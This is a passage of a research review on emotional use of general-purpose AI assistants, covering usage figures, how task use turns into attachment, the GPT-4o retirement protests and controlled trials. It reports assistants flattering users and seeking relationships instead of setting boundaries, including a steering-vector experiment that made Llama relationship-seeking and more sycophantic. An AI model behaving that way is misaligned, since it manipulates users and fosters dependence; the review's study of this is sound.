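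*AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (Bennett School, University of Cambridge, 2025) reports a survey of 750 people in the UK. Nearly 1 in 20 (fewer than 40 people) said they relied on AI for emotional support. About 1 in 5 had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend, and 1 in 50 (about 15 people) had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. Even with a random sample, the 1 in 20 figure would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

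Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children's use of media, found that about one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships, according to Gizmodo. The company studies can't be used to check this figure because Phang and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.

Another weakness of the surveys as evidence about general-purpose assistants is that "AI chatbots" includes companion apps. A teenager who role-plays on Character.AI and one who confides in ChatGPT may give the same answer. Respondents also decide for themselves what "companionship" or "rely" means. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to keep them company on a night bus might reasonably report using it for companionship.

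Sources that depend on what people choose to post are even weaker. Bennett School cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* study that ranked companionship, therapy and guidance on daily life as the top uses of generative AI, based on posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that converted units.

### Why the figures differ so much

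The table lists the main figures from smallest to largest, with the unit that each one counts.

| Unit counted | Behaviour | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Users in one week | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Chatterji and colleagues |
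| Conversations | Affective use of Claude | 2.9% | Anthropic |
| People in the UK | Relying on AI for emotional support | Nearly 5% | Bennett School |
| Conversations, filtered for unique users | Asking Claude for personal guidance | 6% | Anthropic |
| Teenagers | Using chatbots for social interaction and relationships | About 33% | Gizmodo |
| People aged 18 to 34 | Any experience of chatbots for companionship | Nearly 80% | Axios |

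Studies measure different behaviours, but the choice of what to count can by itself produce a wide range of estimates. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 25 messages a week, spread over five conversations. Of these people, 400 have asked it for comfort at some point, and 50 do so in a particular week, each sending four such messages in one conversation. In a survey that asks whether people have ever done this, the correct figure would be 40%. For that week, it would be 5% of users, 1% of conversations or 0.8% of messages.

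The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's estimate. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the 0.15% with a heightened attachment came to 1.2 million people. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that UNU reported, 0.03% of messages was about 5 million a week, or four to five for each of those people. The average user sent more than 20 messages a week in total. The share of messages is much smaller than the share of users because even people with a heightened attachment seem to send most of their messages about other things. At the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in 2026, the same rate would come to 1.8 million people, though the rate may have changed.

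Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone deciding how many crisis counsellors a country needs should count people, because those in trouble need help even if they also use assistants for other things. The share of messages is more useful for describing what an assistant mostly does. Companies that call emotional use rare are right about messages and conversations, but a small share of these can still come from a large number of people.

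### What company data cannot show

Company data shows what people typed or said to one product. It does not show whether they also confide in a friend, a therapist or another chatbot unless they mention it. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people who sought guidance mentioned other sources of support, but the rest may have had support without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked instead. Without that information, we cannot tell whether a chatbot has displaced someone.

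Most of these studies also do not follow individuals. Anthropic's 2025 sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few heavy users did not produce the 2.9%, but the researchers could not see whether anyone returned every night. Anthropic says that the lack of user-level analysis makes emotional dependency hard to study. Phang and colleagues did follow individuals, but only heavy users of one feature.

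Outsiders have limited means of checking the companies' work. University researchers co-wrote both major ChatGPT studies, but OpenAI staff carried out the platform analysis in Phang and colleagues' paper, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions and worked on the trial. No member of Chatterji and colleagues' team saw the content of users' messages. This protected users' privacy, but it also prevented the team from reading a sample of the messages and correcting the labels.

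OpenAI and Anthropic have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so other researchers can test those instructions on public conversations and measure how often they fail. Repeating the original counts would require the companies' records, so a company would have to let independent researchers run their own classifiers on its data, either voluntarily or because a law required it. Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat histories and answer questions about their lives, as Nguyen and colleagues did with conversations from companion apps. Donated histories could show whether people who confide in ChatGPT every night still have someone else to talk to, although people willing to share their most private conversations may not be typical of those who have them.

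## How ordinary use becomes a relationship

Usage figures measure how much emotional conversation people have with assistants, but they don't explain how someone who opened ChatGPT to fix an email ended up telling it about their marriage. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this usually happens by accident, much as two colleagues become friends while working on something else. The typical case, they say, is not a lonely person who downloads a companion app for comfort. Some parts of this account have much better evidence than others.

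### The path from task to confidant

The relationship begins with a practical request, such as help with a tense work email, a list of questions for a doctor or an apology to a partner after a fight. In their comparison of heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, Manoli and colleagues interviewed a father who started by asking ChatGPT general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition.

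Next, the user supplies a personal detail because it helps with the task. ChatGPT can't write a convincing apology without knowing what happened, and an honest account will often include how the user feels about it. This step is mostly a common-sense inference, but there is some evidence that disclosure matters even in a narrow task. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2017 study of a film-recommendation chatbot in which self-disclosure and reciprocity affected users' satisfaction.

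The assistant may then return the draft with some sympathy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude behave in ways that engage, flatter or befriend the user, often building a relationship when they could set a boundary. One possible reason is that developers typically train models to win approval in short, isolated exchanges, although people go on to use them for months. The sympathy also tends to be better than people expect. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated an AI's replies as more supportive than replies from humans.

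A warm reply makes it easier to say more, and doing so with a chatbot carries little social risk. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued a listener that was anonymous, always available and not judgemental, and that they could not burden. The father's conversations widened in this way as he began to confide in ChatGPT about what it was like to live with his son's condition, while still asking about the condition itself.

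Interviews and small studies of companion chatbots suggest that this widening is usually slow. Wu describes a 12-week study of 25 users whose relationships mostly formed gradually, though how much they disclosed varied widely. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports 18 interviews in which relationships seemed to follow the same stages as human ones. Relationships with general-purpose assistants may develop differently, because users have more reasons to open the app and fewer to expect a relationship.

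Memory lets an assistant bring up earlier disclosures in later conversations. If ChatGPT has stored a user's account of a fight with a partner, it can ask about the partner a week later, when the user only wants a restaurant recommendation. Some users also work to preserve continuity themselves. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) examines a Reddit community in which members keep logs of important conversations and have a chatbot describe its own style so that they can paste the description back into its settings. About 13% of the posts discussed memory and continuity. One member wrote in distress that a glitch had erased most of a deep conversation and left the companion with "no memory left". Such posts show that people value continuity, but not that memory created the bond.

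The last step is a habit of returning. Among companion-app users this can become part of the day's routine: the HBS AI Institute mentions a study of 14 Replika users who fitted conversations in before bed or during lunch, sometimes for hours. For ChatGPT, the best evidence comes from the 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day, and at the start and end they said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report the changes:

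| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the shift is "a feature of ordinary exposure". The researchers chose the topics, so the trial can't show how often a task turns personal on its own. Few people have a personal conversation with an assistant every day, and the group closest to ordinary task use barely changed its preferences. The trial does support the later part of the path, in which people who have talked to ChatGPT about their lives become more willing to do so again. But it measured people's stated preferences, not whom they turned to the next time something went wrong.

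Most people don't seem to go all the way from ordinary use to a relationship, and some go no further than apologizing to the assistant. In Phang and colleagues' study, emotional cues became more frequent for only a small group of the heavy voice users.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

If emotional use grows out of practical use, heavy users of an assistant and of a companion app should overlap in what they do, even if they started in different places. Manoli and colleagues asked the 202 people in their survey to rank 16 roles that a chatbot might play. A score of 16 marks the most important role. Some of the averages were:

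| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The top of each list closely matches how the products are marketed. The two groups differ most on romance, and hardly any of the ChatGPT users seem to have treated it as a partner. But both groups ranked adviser highly, and practical questions most easily become personal when people ask for advice. For example, a user might ask about her mortgage and then about whether to leave her partner.

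The 30 interviews, 15 with users of each product, show how people combine the roles. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted companionship, but about half also used it for practical tasks. One woman used it as a writing aid, and one man practised a language with it. Another woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third of the 15 had also come to use it as a confidant or counsellor, especially after a major change in their lives. A 23-year-old student who had moved to a new city and felt isolated said that ChatGPT helped him "like a counselor". He doubted that it was alive, but said deleting the app would feel like killing it. Many of the others resisted using it this way because they thought an AI could not return their feelings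 or because they feared losing control.

A third of 15 is about five people, too few to estimate how many ChatGPT users confide in it. The interviews do show that some people who first use it as a tool come to confide in it, and that they can describe how this happened.

The survey also found no clear differences between users of the two products on most measures of personality and mental health, though Replika users reported more depression, lower incomes and less education. Replika users felt much more love for their chatbot, but both groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally. With 101 people in each group, the survey could have missed modest differences. Still, it gives little support to the idea that companionship and assistance attract different types of people.

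All the interviewees who used Replika reported some improvement in their mental health. One woman, who had largely stopped leaving home because of a visible disability, worked out a plan with her Replika for going out again. Those who used ChatGPT for support said they had become better at managing their emotions. About a third of all interviewees also described negative consequences, including shame about the relationship.

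### Partners who began as tools

The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is for people in relationships with AI, mostly romantic ones, and it had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it. They used a language model to classify its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025.

In 10.2% of the posts, the writer had started a relationship without meaning to, compared with 6.5% where the writer had deliberately looked for one. In the detailed results, 6.6% of the posts, or roughly 100, described unplanned relationships that began with productivity use, although the paper's overview attributes the whole 10.2% to it. Most of the other unplanned relationships began with entertainment or curiosity. More than four-fifths of the posts didn't say how the relationship began. Among those that did, about three in five described an unplanned start, a group that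 includes the roughly two in five that described a start in productivity use.

The stories fit the path closely. One member and "Mac" spent several months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry before any romance. Another opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", then added emoji, then terms of endearment, and finally a name, Edgar Bloom.

These stories could overstate how often relationships start by accident. Members tend to introduce their partners in similar ways, and many stress that they were not lonely or looking for an AI companion. People who expect ridicule have a motive to present love as something that happened to them. Even if the stories are all honest, they could still be unrepresentative, because members who went looking for a companion may prefer not to say so.

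ChatGPT was the most common platform, appearing in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. But Replika users have their own subreddit, so these shares can't show which product leads to more relationships. The sample also includes the month when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which may have increased the number of posts about ChatGPT.

These percentages are shares of posts, and one person can write several. They also depend on the language model that classified the posts. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second model, the two agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several answers, the models' labels overlapped by about half on average.

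Many members say that their relationships help them. About a quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit, 3% described a clear overall harm, and 12.2% mentioned less loneliness. One member, who finds conversation with people exhausting because of borderline personality disorder, wrote that talking to an AI called Solin left them more energy for their human friends. But 9.5% of posts mentioned emotional dependency or addiction, and 4.3% mentioned avoiding real relationships.

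The balance between those figures is weak evidence about AI relationships in general, because the community welcomes positive accounts, Reddit users vote posts to the top, and somebody who gave up a chatbot in disgust has little reason to join. Forum posts can establish that an experience exists and show how people understand it. They can also suggest hypotheses, such as the idea that these relationships start unplanned, that researchers could test on a representative sample. They can't show how common benefit or harm is, or that the chatbot caused either.

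In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities, found with search terms that favoured the language of relationships and attachment. Even so, only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's relationship with their own bot.

### Who turns to general-purpose models for support

Studies from 2026 find a wider group of users than r/MyBoyfriendIsAI suggests. Huang and colleagues looked beyond companion forums to Reddit communities about AI, mental health and religion, and found people using general-purpose models to cope with loneliness and distress, rehearse difficult conversations, and think about faith and the meaning of life. Many wanted help with a problem rather than a companion. Some used a model alongside friends, therapists or a religious community, and others used it instead. The researchers caution that people who post on Reddit may not represent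 other users.

Surveys avoid some of that difficulty. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of AI users had turned to it for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented, but the practice was widespread across the population. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a poll finding that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Neither figure shows how many of these people began by using AI for a task.

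People who do form a relationship with ChatGPT often work hard to keep it stable. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people writing behavioural instructions to preserve a companion's character. It identifies model updates, which OpenAI controls, as a particular threat to that character.

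### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. Many people had time to get used to its manner, even though the model changed during that period and OpenAI reversed an overly flattering update in April 2025. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to the older model. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

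The protest began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model, GPT-5, was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. It also tried to make GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI later said that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

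Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the model a partner in a creative business and its loss a huge blow.

Many people also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that keeping the old model available might have prevented that anger. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may have exaggerated their feelings for a public audience.

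Not all reactions were emotional. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an early study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking user who found the new model's performance uneven.

In September 2025, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore end up talking to a different model just when they wanted GPT-4o.

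On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Supporters circulated petitions, one with more than 23,000 names, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the February retirement.

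About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of work, but nearly 63% of those also cited trust or the relationship. For these users, practical help and attachment seem to have developed together, as we would expect if people who use the model for tasks come to confide in it. The posts came from people who used a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, and the 6,270 accounts are a tiny share of ChatGPT users, so the figures can't show what other users thought.

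The protest over GPT-4o's replacement shows that some users were attached to the model, but not whether their attachment was unhealthy. That depends on how it affected their lives, which is rarely clear from posts about losing the model. OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so a protest by attached users could look like proof that the company was right to replace it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But people also protest when a company removes a tool they work with, and many of the posts were ordinary complaints about choice, notice and quality.

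After GPT-4o's February retirement from ChatGPT, developers could still use some versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the version closest to ChatGPT's from that interface four days later, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the interface altogether.

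Some supporters are still trying to get GPT-4o back. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numerical settings produced by training, but not its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without OpenAI.

Later models have attracted similar loyalty. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called the news "painful" and said the model's replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Another petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the retirement of ChatGPT's older voice modes, planned for 11 December 2026. Its reasons mainly concern work, education and accessibility, so not every campaign to save a feature is evidence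 of attachment.

### Grief after personality updates

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the loss of GPT-4o with an earlier loss on the companion app Replika. They examined 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, Boles reports. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and some adult subscribers experienced the change as a romantic rejection. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, and they reportedly found the new model colder.

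The researchers classified posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased in both. About 20% of posts about Replika that expressed a loss related to attachment mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", as did about 15% of such posts about ChatGPT.

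Comparing posts from before and after each update makes it likely that the updates caused much of the change. The comparison is weaker evidence that a companion app produces deeper grief than an assistant. Replika removed a sexual feature without warning, while OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance and soon brought the old model back. A general ChatGPT forum also attracts people who are annoyed about code or usage limits. The researchers measured the words in posts, not clinical depression. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and he can't say how much of the reaction comes from the users rather than the design of the apps.

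How people interpret a change may matter more than the change itself. *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, describes users who believe that their companion still exists but that the company has trapped or altered it. When a loss seems reversible, some of them get stuck trying to restore the old personality. GPT-4o's users had good reason to think their loss was reversible, because OpenAI had already restored the model once, in August 2025. That probably relieved many of them, but it may also have made the final retirement harder to accept.

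De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself. He thinks it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, but that it also exposes them to harm from a company's decisions. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI said that losing access to an AI companion had felt like the death of a good friend, but also that the companion had helped them more than any therapist or counsellor and was helping them set up a mental health journal. Their grief shows how much they had come to depend on the companion, but not that they would have been better off without it.

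## What controlled trials found about effects on users

Researchers cannot observe how a chatbot user would have fared over the same months without the chatbot, so they compare different people. Those comparisons are easy to get wrong, because people who talk to a chatbot a lot may already differ from everyone else before they start.

If a survey finds that the heaviest users of ChatGPT are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or lonely people may use ChatGPT more because they have more empty evenings. Something else, such as a divorce, could also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The survey results would be the same in each case. Following people over time helps somewhat, since loneliness that came before the heavy use can't be a result of it, but it doesn't rule out a common cause like the divorce.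 *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. That kind of link can appear even if something else, such as an illness, caused all three.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups at random, so each group should have similar numbers of lonely or recently divorced people. A later difference between the groups therefore probably comes from what the researchers assigned. But if participants choose how long to chat, the link between chat time and loneliness is only a correlation, even within a trial.

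### The 28-day trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers recruited 2,539 adults online in the United States, and 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Participants either typed, spoke to a neutral voice instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient", or spoke to an engaging voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They were also assigned to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), a non-personal one (such as ideas for budgeting), or topics of their own choice. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

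On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Both scores fell by about 0.02 a week, or 0.08 over the trial. On the eight-question loneliness scale, that is less than the effect of changing one answer by one step. These changes can't be attributed to ChatGPT because everyone in the trial used it, and a holiday or a change of season might have had the same effect.

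The differences between groups, which the trial could test, were also small. Fang and colleagues analysed them in two ways. One analysis used every weekly questionnaire, accounted for the similarity among each person's answers, and found no statistically significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. The other compared final scores after adjusting for early ones and found several effects. On the five-point dependence scale, users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower than people who typed, and users of the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. People with personal topics scored 0.06 lower on dependence than people who chose their own, but 0.03 higher on loneliness.

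The second analysis seems to overstate how certain its results are. Its table lists 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model, but only 981 people took part. Five rows of data per person would make 4,905 rows, and subtracting the nine quantities the model estimates leaves exactly 4,896. If the analysis counted each person five times, its margins of error are too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. With wider margins, dependence would still be lower with the engaging voice than with text, but the differences for personal topics could easily be due to chance.

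Both analyses also adjusted for how much time people spent with ChatGPT, although the voices appear to have increased that time. Participants spent an estimated 4.4 minutes a day with ChatGPT when typing, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. If an engaging voice does harm by making conversations longer, the adjustment would hide some of that harm.

### What time spent can and cannot show

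Time spent was related to all four outcomes. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 to nearly 28. In the second analysis, each standard deviation of extra daily time was associated with 0.11 points more emotional dependence, 0.04 more problematic use, 0.03 more loneliness and 0.05 less socialising. The researchers set only a minimum time, so most of the variation came from participants' own choices, but Fang and colleagues wrote in the heading for these results that daily use "impacts" loneliness and socialising.

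Phang and colleagues, reporting on the same trial, show that the direction of cause is hard to determine. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the link existed before the trial began. Longer use was also correlated with a drop in socialising over the month (−0.217), a relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

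Yet people who started with little social contact tended to gain some. This is probably regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually quiet week will probably report more contact later, whatever they do with ChatGPT. Adjusting for starting scores partly corrects for this, but it doesn't account for events during the trial. A participant whose partner left in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also see fewer people.

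A better test would assign how much time people spend with the chatbot, or take it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) takes the second approach with ChatGPT, and its title states the result. Its researchers chose to study ChatGPT before they received funding from OpenAI. The finding is more direct evidence of cause than the time-spent figures, because it shows what changes when people stop using the chatbot. It does not show which kind of use was responsible. Someone who stops confiding in ChatGPT may also stop asking it for recipes, and may spend the time saved with other people.

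### Do practical topics prevent dependence?

At the end of the 28-day trial, emotional dependence did not differ significantly between people with non-personal topics and people who chose their own topics. The non-personal group scored 0.01 lower in one analysis and 0.02 higher in the other. This suggests that emotional reliance does not come only from emotional conversation.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Among people assigned those topics, dependence rose by 0.05 points more with each standard deviation of extra daily time than it did among people who chose their own topics. But if the analysis counted each participant five times, correcting for this would raise the p-value from 0.006 to about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if the pattern is real, people may have used ChatGPT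 for longer because they had become dependent on it.

The paper's discussion section says that non-personal conversations generally led to more emotional dependence, which the main results don't show. It also says that longer non-personal use led to less socialising. Longer use was associated with less socialising in that group, but the relationship was only about a third as steep as among people who chose their own topics.

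The result for problematic use is more robust, since it would hold after the correction for repeated rows. Among people who already showed signs of losing control over their use after the first week, those assigned non-personal topics ended the trial with higher scores than those who chose their own. By the paper's estimates, someone who scored 2 out of 5 after the first week would finish about 0.23 points higher with non-personal topics. For someone with the average early score of 1.2, the topic would make almost no difference. However, few people scored as high as 2, and the topics may already have affected the early scores, which were measured after a week of the assigned topics.

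Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot more for decisions and problem-solving than for comfort. That would fit the endless loops of questions and answers that the UBC researchers found on Reddit.

Some of the non-personal topics also involved feelings. The list included a three-day trip to Paris and an explanation of inflation for a child, but also whether to confront a noisy neighbour and how to talk to a colleague who kept missing deadlines. Participants could change the subject and could use their accounts for anything outside the daily session.

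Dependence was low throughout the trial. The average score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5, so most people disagreed that, for example, they could not bear to lose access to the chatbot. Because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, they would have missed any rise in the first few days. They found no evidence that keeping to practical topics protects people from dependence, but they also could not show whether practical use makes people dependent, because every group used ChatGPT.

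### Microsoft's study of emotional use

For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, followed 149 people for five weeks in July and August 2024. The 60 people in the baseline group used the internet and AI as they normally would. The other 89 used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about their lives, stress, health or social situations, or to try to befriend the chatbot. (Fang and colleagues count Pi as a companion chatbot.) The researchers balanced the two groups by gender, previous AI use and reported mental health conditions, and deliberately recruited many lonely people.

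On a scale from 1 to 5, attachment scores rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the baseline group, a difference of 33 percentage points. These percentages measure changes in scores, where moving from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase, not the share of people who became attached. At the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

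The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 64 percentage points. Attachment was also one of 20 outcomes in the main table, where about one false positive would be expected by chance if nothing had changed. The evidence that people came to see the chatbots as more empathetic is stronger. Part of the rise in attachment may also come from the instructions, which included trying to build a friendship among the suggested activities. In addition, the active group rated the chatbot they had been using, while the baseline group rated AI in general.

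Dependence on AI changed by almost the same amount in both groups. The difference was −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to 10, so this small study could have missed a modest effect. In the active group, people who already used AI more than once a week had a smaller rise in attachment than infrequent users, but a larger rise in withdrawal symptoms, a sign of dependence.

The results for people's wider lives were mixed. At the end, 33% of active users agreed that AI was a primary source of their mental health and emotional support, compared with 8% of the baseline group. Active users disagreed less firmly with the statement that AI had worsened their mental health, though only five of the 89 agreed with it. One of the five described telling Gemini about their depression and repeatedly being referred to a suicide hotline they had said they didn't need.

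About two-thirds of active users reported liking time with other people more by the end, but the change was not significantly larger than in the baseline group. Some active users said the chatbot's advice had helped them avoid conflict.

### Models made to seek a relationship

The evidence above does not show how much the chatbot's own manner matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this directly in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available general-purpose model from Meta, behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user.

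As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, *v*, a fixed list of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to its activations. They then replaced the activations *a* at one layer with *a* + λ*v*. At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. At λ = 1 it was warm, joked, simulated emotions and claimed experiences of its own, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but in tests they were much easier than steering for users to undo by asking the model to behave differently.

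The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to one of five versions of the model, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model could use summaries of their earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions a month later.

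After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. But over the month, the relationship-seeking models increased sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6 points and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6. Both effects were strongest at a steering strength of λ = 0.5. The most intense version was less appealing, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine put people off. Stronger steering also made the model more sycophantic, so some of these effects may come from flattery.

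About 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as "wanting" without "liking". They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. They treat this trend in questionnaire answers as a sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

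At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a single-session study, although people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Overall, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

Despite this attachment, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which combined loneliness and social contact (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month. A minority of users could still have been helped or harmed, and the comparison was between warmer and colder models, not between using AI and going without it.

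People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, and scored nearly 9 points higher on reliance. This seems to conflict with the ChatGPT trial, where personal topics did not increase dependence, but the two trials measured reliance differently. Kirk and colleagues measured it partly by whether people had acted on the model's advice or used its information, and a debate about UK policy gives people less to act on than a conversation about their career. Fang and colleagues asked about needing the chatbot and being unable to bear losing it, which is much closer to emotional reliance.

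Giving the model summaries of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed the difference. Participants also thought relationship-seeking models remembered more about them, even when the models had no memory of earlier sessions. Memory may matter more over years of use than over 20 short conversations.

### Trials that found benefit or no effect

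Studies find the clearest benefits when they measure people just before and after they talk to a chatbot. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people reported less loneliness after each day's session than before it, and the improvement was greater than people predicted. The researchers acknowledge that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. The improvement per session generally shrank over the week, much as the appeal of the relationship-seeking models faded.

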